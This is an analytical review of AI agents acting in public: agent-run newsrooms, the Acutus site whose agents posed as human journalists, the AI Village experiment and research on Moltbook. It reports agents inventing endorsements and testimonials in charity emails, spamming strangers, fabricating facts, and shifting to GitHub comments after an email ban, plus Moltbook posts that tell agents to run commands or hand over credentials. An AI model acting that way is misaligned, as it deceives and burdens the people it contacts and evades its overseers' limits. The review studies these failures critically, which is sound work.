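Original reporting would qualify, and another applicant, Winnie, claimed that it could interview people for case studies. It later reported to Pachal that it had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations. It had received one reply, from Pachal himself, and had carried out no interviews. These are the agent's own figures, so its outbox would be better evidence. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that the approach never works. If each organisation had a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, an agent would still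 fail with all 63 about one time in 25. Unknown human freelancers get ignored too, and nobody sent the same requests from a person for comparison. (Agents in the AI Village, a field experiment, have also tried emailing journalists who cover games.)

Pachal advises operators to stop approaching people who probably dislike AI and instead post an agent's work in public, where interested customers can come to it. He cites the earnings of an agent called Zack Addy that did this. Earnings alone would not show that the approach is profitable, because the operator also has to pay to run the model and may spend time choosing and checking its work.

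### Newsrooms made of agents

Agents have had more success at outlets built around them, where they work mostly from material that is already public. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, the US site RuntimeWire published details of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents more than three hours before WIRED, although it had nobody at the conference where OpenAI disclosed them. Its founder, Ryan Merket, spotted the disclosure, decided it was news and gave his agents a transcript, and the story was online about six minutes later. Merket puts his own name on every story, but many go out automatically or with little oversight. *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* (Ingram) reports that the site published 1,627 of 71,796 drafts in its first 11 weeks and costs about $100 a day, or just under $5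 per published story. RuntimeWire is one of five outlets in Kahn's feature for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, and the human role differs at each. At Italy's Redazione Zero, no person selects or approves stories, though the publisher writes the rules and decides on corrections. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes the other three. The editor-in-chief of Montreal's Journal Métro verifies every draft, while Arizona's Tucson Daily Brief publishes routine items automatically but has a person review more sensitive ones. Croatia's Moj Kraj scores about 100 drafts a day and rejects most of them. Kahn did not audit the accuracy of any of the five outlets.

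### The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, which opened on 29 December 2025, did not tell the people it contacted that its reporters were software. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, writes in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the email gave the article's title in advance and framed the subject in a loaded way. It offered only a written question and answer. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who put it through an AI detector, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, and published his investigation in Model Republic, the nonprofit's own outlet.

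Landymore gives the evidence in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Web searches found no reporter called Michael Chen who matched the email. A detector rated 97 per cent of the site's articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's publicly accessible code supports the result, with references to a "reporter agent" and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". The site's data feed also described a five-step editorial review in which a human did only one step, and the whole review took a median of 44 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 180 words in that time, so the human can hardly have checked most articles properly.

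The code also had a field for background information that the AI could use in its questions and stories. This suggests that somebody was choosing the subjects and slant, and that the agents were pursuing an operator's goals under invented names.

It is unclear how many people the agents interviewed. Tom's Hardware reports that fake writers gathered real quotes. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, a summary by a group that campaigns against AI development, notes that many quotes appear to come from existing web pages. Both accounts could be true, but of different articles.

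A request for comment can also do harm without producing a quote. John Sherman, a critic of the AI industry, had talked about burning data centres on his podcast. For an article attacking him, Acutus asked every organisation listed as a client of his consulting firm whether it intended to keep working with him. Clients who thought a journalist was asking might well have worried about appearing in the story.

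Johnston's headline goes further, claiming that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. A super PAC is a US political fund that can raise unlimited money. This one, Leading the Future, has $125 million. The claim depends on a chain of connections, some much better supported than others.

| Connection | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm | Novus's president wrote two of the four X posts linking to the site; almost all its articles favoured Novus's clients or their causes | Circumstantial |
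| Novus to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm | Novus names it as a client | Documented |
| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| Leading the Future to OpenAI | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funds the super PAC | Documented for Brockman, not for the company |
| Leading the Future paying for Acutus | Johnston infers it from the connections above | Circumstantial |

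Novus may well have been involved in the site, given whose interests the articles served. But a public relations firm works for many clients, so having Targeted Victory as one of them doesn't show that Targeted Victory or the super PAC paid for this project. Landymore rightly calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Pachal later wrote of "funding traced back to" the super PAC, which overstates what Johnston found. Invoices or bank records would show who paid. OpenAI and Leading the Future have distanced themselves from the site, and it stopped publishing after the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

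### Why sources did not answer

An editor can judge a draft by reading it, and loses only a few minutes if it is bad. Someone who agrees to an interview has to give up time and trust the interviewer to quote them fairly before seeing any of the article. Pachal thinks people ignore agents because the person behind the request evidently didn't think the request was worth their own time. A personal email from a human reporter at least shows that someone spent ten minutes on it, which Winnie's emails couldn't show because an agent can easily write hundreds of them.

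Disclosure may also have reduced the number of replies Winnie got, since experiments have found that people trust a message less when its sender admits to using AI. But disclosure doesn't rule out interviews. Amanda Hoover of Business Insider built an interviewing agent with software from the voice company ElevenLabs and sent it into live online interviews. She told her subjects what it was and why she was using it, and they talked to it even though it flattered them and skipped follow-up questions. Pachal says they cooperated because they knew Hoover and because the interviews were openly an experiment about AI.

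Hoover's agent had a known journalist and an established publication behind it, while Winnie had neither. "Michael Chen" appeared to represent a publication and had a story about a bill that Calvin's group had reason to care about. The three cases differ in too many ways to show how much disclosure mattered. A fair test would send identical requests with and without the disclosure, and with and without a named editor to call, but it would deceive some recipients.

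Concealed agents are also harder to count than open ones. Acutus had published 94 articles over several months before Calvin passed on an email that looked slightly wrong. A more convincing "reporter" might have got an answer without anyone noticing.

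## A field experiment: the AI Village

The AI Village gives AI agents their own computers, internet accounts and a shared chat, sets them open-ended goals and publishes a record of what they do. Sage, a US nonprofit, has run it since April 2025. The agents have raised money for charity, sold merchandise and sent strangers hundreds of emails. Anyone can look up the instruction that led to an email, whereas outsiders could not see what MJ Rathbun's operator had typed or what the owners of iLands agents had asked for.

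### How the Village runs

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, Sage's account of the first month, credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they did. Sage started with four agents. *How the AI Village works*, by Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, describes the setup as of June 2026. The agents run in the same kind of loop as OpenClaw's, but they can also type and click on a screen, and Sage's server sends the model a screenshot after each action.

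After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to keep, then starts a new session with only those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them and can lose important facts. Binksmith says an agent will sometimes drop the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

Each agent has a Google account, with email, and a GitHub account. Sage usually sets a new goal on Monday by posting in the chat, and sends one to four more messages during the week. In the early months, viewers could write in the chat too. Binksmith says this lasted until August 2025, but Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that it ended midway through a sales contest that finished in July.

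| Run | Models | Running time | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, April–May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o at first; later o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 2 hours a day for 30 days | Viewers and staff in the chat |
| Global poverty, October 2025 | Four Claude models, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | 38 hours | Staff messages only |
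| Acts of kindness, December 2025 | Four Claude models, three GPT-5 versions, two Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 hours | Staff messages only |
| Fundraiser, April 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro; Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 near the end | Meant to be similar to 2025 | Staff messages in the chat; supporters commented elsewhere |

Some of these figures are approximate. The project's timeline, on Sage's AI Digest website, lists the first fundraiser at 38 days and 66 hours. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of tests that use real-world tasks, lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only", which fits the later runs better than the first one. It puts the cost at about $50,000 a year. Binksmith's figure for June was around $10,000 a month, but the Village had grown by then. According to the project's blog,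 AI Village, the Village had 27 agents in late August 2026, each on a different model, and 11 more in a side village open to humans.

### $1,984 and then $510

In 2025, the agents' goal was to choose a charity and raise as much as they could for it. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. It set up the first donation page, ran an account on X, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. The other agents spent much of their time on planning documents and progress trackers, until staff urged them to do something else. Viewers helped the agents but also distracted them by getting them to build an arcade game, watch cat videos and teach maths in Spanish.

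A year later, newer models raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, 74 per cent less, even though they produced much more, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donations had come from people following the agents. Viewers could also no longer help or prod the agents, because the chat was closed to them, and AI agents were less of a novelty. The agents had just spent a week on sites for other agents, so they aimed most of their promotion at AIs, which rarely donate.

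The rules had changed too. In 2025, agents could write to whomever they liked. By 2026 they needed permission to approach people who had not contacted them first. Sage gave them a tool for requesting it during the campaign, but a bug swallowed all the requests on its first day, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. (A Claude model writes the site's summaries of each goal, and Sage warns that they may contain mistakes.)

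The totals are also so small that a few dozen people could decide them. The $510 came from 17 donors, who gave $30 each on average, so about 50 more donors giving that amount would have closed the gap with 2025. A livestream can easily gain or lose 50 interested viewers for reasons unrelated to the agents' skill. To measure ability, Sage would have to run the 2025 and 2026 models at the same time, in separate villages with the same charity, rules and access to viewers, and repeat the experiment several times.

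People still influenced the second campaign, even though the chat was closed. GPT-5.4 assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until a supporter called Minuteandone pointed out that it could. The same person reported broken links, suggested making a game, and objected that the site's thank-you letters were misleading because the agents had not written them. The agents fixed the problems quickly. Some of the improvement that might be credited to better models therefore came from this volunteer's help.

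The agents also believed for weeks that they had beaten the previous year's total, because they had found $232 on one old fundraising page and mistaken it for the full amount. After Binksmith told them the real figure, one agent published a correction on DEV Community, a site for programmers. At that point the campaign had raised $320.

### Followers, bans and 187,270 comments

The X account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in 2025 attracted hundreds of followers, while GPT-5.4's got barely ten in 2026. The earlier account could draw followers from a live audience in the chat, so this comparison has the same weakness as the totals.

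The agents planned for o1 to comment on Reddit until it had enough karma, the site's measure of reputation, to post in relevant groups. Reddit suspended it for being a bot before it got that far. o1's successor, o3, tried the same thing and was also banned, according to AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*. By October 2025, Reddit was blocking the agents' connection before they could sign up. The Claude models would not tick boxes labelled "I am not a robot".

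The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible, let the agents join under accounts marked "(bot)". In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself there as an AI agent, named the organisation running it and asked for donations. Someone on the forum replied by pointing the agents to the site's rules, calling their comments promotional and possibly spam, and adding that nobody had explained what Doctors Without Borders had to do with effective altruism. Two updates by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) ended up with negative scores, apparently −4 and −8.

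This audience was probably as friendly as any the agents could have found, since Sage itself has loose ties to the movement. But readers knew from the label who was speaking, and the reply complained about advertising, not about AI. A human who posted three fundraising notices in a week might have got the same answer.

Agents met no such resistance on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. When Tekofsky wrote about it, the site had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the comments, or 99.9 per cent. The activity was mostly one program repeating itself, although the comment count alone would have suggested a busy community. Sage's rules may have encouraged this, because agents needed approval to contact people but not to contact other AIs.

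### How a refusal became "deploying globally"

On 20 October 2025, Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that helped people check which benefits they qualified for. Unable to use Reddit, the agents began emailing charities about the page. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows one claim through these emails.

Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, was the only organisation to send a real answer. Two of its staff replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both said no. The claim then developed as follows:

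1. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". The reply did not say this.
2. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of a product.
3. In emails to other charities, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and that a senior director had tested it. It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had checked how fast the page loaded. In fact o3 had done that.
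4. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were joining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added that Heifer saw a use for it in addiction recovery.
5. Opus 4.1, which had read its own refusal correctly, came to describe the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Over two weeks spent on this goal and the next, the four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained false statements, including invented endorsements. Most also went to addresses the agents had made up, which did more than any safeguard to keep the false endorsements from reaching charities. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

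The false claim even got into the project's own records. Sonnet 4.5, the model that first made the claim, wrote AI Digest's summary *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), which states that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener".

Agents did pass errors to each other through the chat, but that may not explain all of this. In an earlier run, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, and the other agents believed in it for more than eight hours of work. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* argues that groups of agents face pressures that single agents do not, which is a reason to study them in settings like this one.

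But the next goal shows that the agents could make false claims without a rumour to start them off. They built a daily word puzzle and emailed games journalists about it. Their first messages were mostly accurate, but after five to ten emails, Opus wrote that many teachers already used the game, Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations had adopted it, and 3.7 Sonnet supplied invented testimonials. Sonnet 4.5 had told one YouTuber from the start that it had followed the channel "for years". The rumour explains why the name Heifer kept appearing, but not why the emails grew more impressive. Promotional emails usually contain endorsements and user numbers, and a model that has none to report can still make them up.

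Sage found no stated plan to deceive in the Claude models' reasoning. Opus 4.1's notes, which were included in every prompt, contained both the refusal and the talk of social proof. The post calls this doublethink, but the model may simply have continued from the talk of social proof because only that suited a sales pitch.

In a later and much larger search, Sage checked 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and did find 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent said it would fabricate something, such as a web address or an action it had not taken, and then did so. This rate doesn't measure how often the agents misled people, because it counts only stated intentions and so would leave out the Heifer emails.

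An agent that relies on its notes can also mistake its own guess for a fact. When o3 needed a Twitter account, it made up a placeholder name and password. If its shortened notes keep the name but omit that it was invented, o3 can't tell in the next session. Similarly, in 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro listed some discussions to avoid because agents there were repeating themselves. When it condensed its notes, it changed the reason to preventing "context collapse within the simulation".

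### Rob Pike's thank-you letter

On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. Appreciation is hard to get quickly from strangers, but sent emails are easy to count, and the agents developed a careful procedure for proving they had sent them. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that their tally was 157 by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business.

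One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the web. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the event from the Village's public data. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It typed the message in Gmail over several short sessions and sent it about six minutes after finding the address. It had written to two other well-known programmers in the previous half-hour.

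The message praised Pike's work at length and thanked him for showing that the best solutions remove complexity. Pike posted it on Bluesky with an obscene reply. He attacked the AI industry for its spending and its damage to the environment and society, then for having its machines thank him for simpler software. He wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

Willison objected to Sage letting agents email strangers without a person checking the messages first, though not to testing what agents do with vague goals. He thought Sage's November article about the charity emails had missed the point by focusing on the agents' mistakes, since even an accurate email would have taken up a stranger's time, and only a human should decide to do that. He also criticised the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the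 experiment.

Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not worked out what to do about it. He conceded that Sage should probably have acted after the poverty emails. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but said the reaction had been more negative than Sage expected. He also defended the project, saying it was "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals (Hawking, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*).

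Binksmith is probably right about the time, since deleting an email takes seconds, but Pike was objecting to a company's software offering him gratitude. Other recipients were annoyed for simpler reasons. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not kindness and asked for confirmation that they had discussed it.

On 26 December, Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Within the hour it also banned comments and code changes on GitHub, because some agents were already preparing those instead. The agents spent the rest of the day writing a guide to kindness based on consent. In April 2026, Sage added the approval tool. An agent now has to submit the recipient and the text, and Sage allows the message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. This moved the agents'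 first approaches to people from the watched or unwatched level to the approved level.

Like OpenClaw's rules, these depend on the agents following their prompt. Willison first thought that Sage should take away the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere.

### Model families under the same goal

Every agent in a run gets the same goal, tools and chat, so the Village seems well suited to comparing models. The emails from October and November 2025 are the clearest example.

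| Model | Emails | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | About 300 attempted | Mostly with false claims |
| GPT-5 | 7 | Similar false endorsements |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | Accurate |
| o3 | None | None |

Sage tentatively named Gemini 2.5 Pro its most honest agent. But Gemini stopped after seven emails, and the Claude models typically began to embellish their descriptions of the puzzle game only after five to ten. Gemini's seven accurate emails therefore look no different from the start of a Claude campaign. They still count somewhat in its favour, because GPT-5's seven were already inaccurate. A fair comparison would look at each model's first seven emails, then have every model write 70.

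The difference in how much the models did is more convincing because it appeared under several goals. Claude models kept acting, so they raised most of the 2025 money, won the sales contest with $126 in profit and sent most of the spam. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 drifted from their goals and spent weeks on spreadsheets. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give up. It blamed its own misplaced clicks on computer faults and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI".

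Newer models have lost some of these habits. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 did not invent resources as o3 had, and that Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed in the Village, got worse. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, from July 2026, describes a manifesto that Gemini wrote after running for more than 1,400 hours, in which it claimed "irrefutable proof" that a hostile intelligence was working through its computer. Sage asked the other agents to talk to Gemini and let them take over Gemini's computer.

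That history makes it hard to tell which behaviors come from the model itself. Sage normally runs one copy of each model, with one growing set of notes. Once Gemini had recorded several faults in its computer, every later prompt included those notes, giving it reason to expect another. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says that agents choose what to remember and can develop a persona through those choices. A true disposition should also appear in a fresh copy with empty notes. Sage ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 for four months, with different software around it, and noticed no major difference in competence, but nobody has published a similar comparison for Gemini's gloom.

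### Full logs and changing conditions

The project's best feature is its logs, which let Willison establish in about a day which model had emailed Pike, when, and on what instruction. In June 2026, Sage released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and it has since offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*. Researchers can use the transcripts to count things that Sage has only described, such as how many emails each model wrote before its first false claim.

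Runs with similar goals are hard to compare because so much else changes between them. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) covers a week in June 2026 with nearly the same goal as the poverty run. The strongest agents wrote an offline first-aid guide covering 14 topics and got Bing to list it. This was more useful than sending 300 emails and didn't bother anyone. But the agents now ran on better models and also needed permission to write to strangers, so it's unclear from this run whether they had become more considerate or were only more restricted.

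Sage could use the side village to separate some of these causes. It could give both villages the same goal, models and rules, and see what difference human company makes. It could also delete the line about social proof from a copy of Opus 4.1's notes and have the model write to charities with each version of the notes, with staff reading the emails in place of the charities. Neither test would take any outsider's time.

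The people who received the emails had not agreed to take part. The message to Pike ended with a notice that conversations with the agent are public by default, so a recipient who wrote back to complain could become part of the published data. Universities usually require an ethics review before researchers involve people in an experiment. In September 2025, when the agents' goal was to run a study on human subjects, Sage had to stop them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. The agents recruited 39 people, then discovered that they had left out the condition they meant to test.

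## What agents do on a network of their own

Moltbook is a discussion site modeled on Reddit. In principle, only AI agents can post, comment and vote in its topic boards, called submolts, and people can only read. The site opened in January 2026 and has gathered millions of public posts, so researchers can study far more agents there than in the AI Village. But they know much less about each one, because Moltbook's agents have thousands of owners who instruct them in private, whereas Sage publishes the goals it sets for its agents. People also wrote some of the Moltbook posts themselves.

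### Launch, sale and decline

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr created the site. Owners signed up their agents and confirmed ownership on X. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports only 429 posts before activity took off on 30 January. By the end of the next day there were 44,411 posts, and 12,684 agents had posted or created a board.

A few themes made the site famous. An agent account founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with a post that declared "The Church of Molt is open" and offered 63 places for prophets. Others wrote about being conscious, called humanity obsolete or seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity", the imagined point at which machine progress outruns human control. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes the excitement and the memecoin that rose by 1,800 per cent because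 of it.

The posts with the most votes were often advertisements. Four of the ten most upvoted posts in January named a crypto token in the title. The top post, "A Message from Shellraiser", had 316,857 upvotes, about 25 times the number of agents that had posted or created a board. Either accounts that never posted were voting in huge numbers or someone had inflated the count.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Neowin's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the social media platform for AI agents* says the founders were to start on 16 March and the deal was due to close that month. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says it represented Octane AI, a company known for an app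 for online shops, in the sale.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October and collected 4.19 million posts by 184,909 agents. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90 per cent. In early October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined in each day.

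### Who was posting

Moltbook claimed about 1.5 million agents in its first week. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 per person, and that an owner could register more with a simple loop.

The ratio is easy to misread because most of those agents never posted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,894 had posted by 2 February. If the 17,000 people Wiz reported owned all of them, each person had about 1.2 posting agents on average. Some owners ran fleets, however. Among roughly 22,000 early agents, Ning Li found 1,448 groups of three or more whose names differed only by a number or suffix. The largest group had 167 members, enough to make one person's view look like a consensus.

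The site had left its database open, including API keys, so Wiz could have posed as any agent. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, someone used an agent's credentials to publish a dramatic post that went viral. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

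Moltbook has since fixed the flaws Wiz reported, according to Fortune (2026). But an owner still holds the key to their agent's account and can post through it by hand or with a script. The site requires posters to solve a puzzle meant to keep people out. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk* that a person can solve it manually or get a language model to do it.

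### Ning Li's timing test

Ning Li tried to separate agents from people using only the times of their posts. An agent that visits Moltbook when a timer, called a heartbeat, wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent that a person prompts at will should post at uneven ones. The coefficient of variation measures this unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean.

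Here are two invented agents with five posts each, and so four gaps:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in hours | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 13 |
| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Squared differences from the mean | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 9, 9, 9, 81 |
| Average of those squares | 0.5 | 27 |
| Standard deviation (square root) | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.18 | 1.3 |

Both agents post every four hours on average, but Li's thresholds classify one as autonomous (a score below 0.5) and the other as human-influenced (a score above 1). Anything in between is mixed.

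Li applied the test to 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. Of the 55,932 agents in the data, only 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Li classified 15.3 per cent of those as autonomous, 29.9 per cent as mixed and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. Li could not classify the other 82 per cent of agents, which people leave out when they quote the last figure as the share of Moltbook run by humans.

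The test can easily misclassify an agent as a person. Agent B might be a person who wrote four posts in an evening and went to bed, or an agent running on an hourly timer on a laptop that its owner closed for the night.

Agents also don't post on every visit. Suppose an agent visits exactly every four hours and posts at random on a quarter of its visits. The coefficient is then √(1 − p), where p is the share of visits that lead to a post, so this agent would score about 0.87 with no human involved. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. Moltbook's instructions in February encouraged agents to engage with others rather than write new posts, and Li's method ignores comments.

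A bigger problem is the shutdown after the security breach, which took the site offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The procedure Li describes removes only gaps shorter than a second, so the shutdown apparently stays in the calculation. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.4, and Li would count it as human-influenced.

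This also weakens Li's main check on the method. The restart forced every owner to log their agent in again, and 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to confirm that irregular accounts had people behind them. But every account that had also posted before the shutdown had one very long gap in its record, which would make it look irregular whoever was writing. An owner who quickly logs an agent back in is paying attention but may not be writing its posts.

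People can also pass as autonomous, because the timing of posts doesn't show who chose the message. A script that publishes someone's own text every four hours would get a very low score, and so would an agent instructed in its persona file to promote a token at every visit.

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the six accounts had a timing score, and four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would have a 51 per cent chance (0.847⁴) of including none from the autonomous group. Posts hostile to humans did fall from 0.43 per cent of the total before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent after it, which Li attributes to people no longer prompting them, though the joke may instead have lost its novelty.

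People very probably staged some of the famous posts. The best evidence comes from tracing individual posts and screenshots, and the 54.8 per cent figure adds little.

### Topics and harmful posts

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the 44,411 posts from January into nine topics. The model had matched human labels on 92 per cent of a 381-post sample. Greetings and small talk made up 32 per cent of the posts, general opinions 20 per cent, and identity, memory and consciousness 11 per cent. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found that consciousness and identity was the largest theme, at 31 per cent, with greetings and community rituals at 16 per cent.

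Their data ran to 4 February, by which time fewer agents were new and introducing themselves. They also used a different method, in which software grouped the titles of English-language posts into 150 clusters and two researchers sorted the clusters into six themes. No theme was set aside for general opinions, so philosophical posts of all kinds probably ended up under consciousness. A classifier rated 89 per cent of the posts in that theme as emotionally neutral and 2 per cent as fearful, a calmer tone than the headlines suggested.

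By mid-March a random sample would have produced a different result again, because more than half of all posts by then were automated commands for minting tokens. These commands also dominate Ayan's count of the site.

Two studies of harmful content reach nearly the same total. 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February with a language model and found that 18.28 per cent were toxic, manipulative or malicious. The same three categories add up to 18.58 per cent in the data from Jiang's team. The totals hide a large difference in what the posts contained:

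| Category | Jiang and colleagues, to 31 January | 10a Labs, to 13 February |
|---|---|---|
| Edgy (irony or mild provocation) | 8.41% | No such category |
| Toxic (insults, harassment) | 10.44% | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | 6.71% | 12.88% |
| Malicious (scams, theft, attack instructions) | 1.43% | 1.48% |

(10a Labs' total includes another 0.22 per cent that its model flagged but did not assign to a category.)

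The agents may have become less insulting and more manipulative in two weeks, but the categories are also hard to tell apart. In the January study, two trained people agreed only moderately about toxicity until they rewrote their guidelines. 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts by hand, found the most disagreement over "manipulative", and warns that its figure for that category may be too high. The definition covers anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience and "love-bombing", so a mock manifesto or a sermon from the Church of Molt could count. Most of the 18 per cent comes from this category, which makes that figure an uncertain measure of danger.

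The malicious posts are more serious, and both studies put them at about 1.5 per cent. 10a Labs had a security specialist check the posts its model flagged. They included attempts to steal credentials, instructions to run commands on the owner's computer, and advice to install untrusted add-ons. Many appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work. A person might scroll past such a post, but an agent with access to its owner's files might follow the instructions in it. Neither study shows how many agents did so.

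Large batches of near-identical posts can distort all these percentages. One agent published 4,535 of them in January, at intervals of under ten seconds. 10a Labs found a campaign that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute, which is 2 per cent of its dataset. Comments had the same problem. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments that Ning Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single script.

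### Short threads and few replies

Agents on Moltbook comment a lot but rarely talk to each other for long. Li, Ma and colleagues found that the typical post received two comments, while one received 20,209. Ning Li found that 94 per cent of comments answered a post directly rather than another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in only 1.09 per cent of cases, compared with the usual 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks.

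That gap is probably real but smaller than it appears. Li's dataset held only 11.6 per cent of the comments on the site, so many return comments would be missing from it. If they were missing at random, the true rate could be as high as 9 per cent. The way agents use the site would also keep the rate low. Li found that 86 per cent of first contacts happened when an agent came across a new post in its feed. An agent that sees a different feed four hours later, and has kept no note of who commented on its work, has no particular reason to visit the commenter's account.

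The later data of De Marzo and colleagues show somewhat deeper conversations. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13 per cent consisted entirely of direct replies to the post, and the longest chain was typically three comments. This doesn't contradict Li's figure, which covers every thread, because large discussions have more chances to branch. As discussions grew, they became wider but hardly any deeper.

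Agents lose interest in posts quickly, as people do. A ten-hour-old post on Moltbook receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, and earlier research found the same pattern on Twitter. But upvotes rise less steeply with comments on Moltbook than on Reddit. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo's team ruled out downvotes and the author's reputation, among other causes, but could not explain the difference.

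### Gossip on Moltbook and PTT

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook's first seven weeks with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board where people write in Mandarin. The study defined gossip as talk that passes judgement on someone outside the conversation, and used Claude Sonnet to look for it in 1,500 random posts from each site. The model found gossip in 35.4 per cent of the PTT posts and 2.5 per cent of the Moltbook posts.

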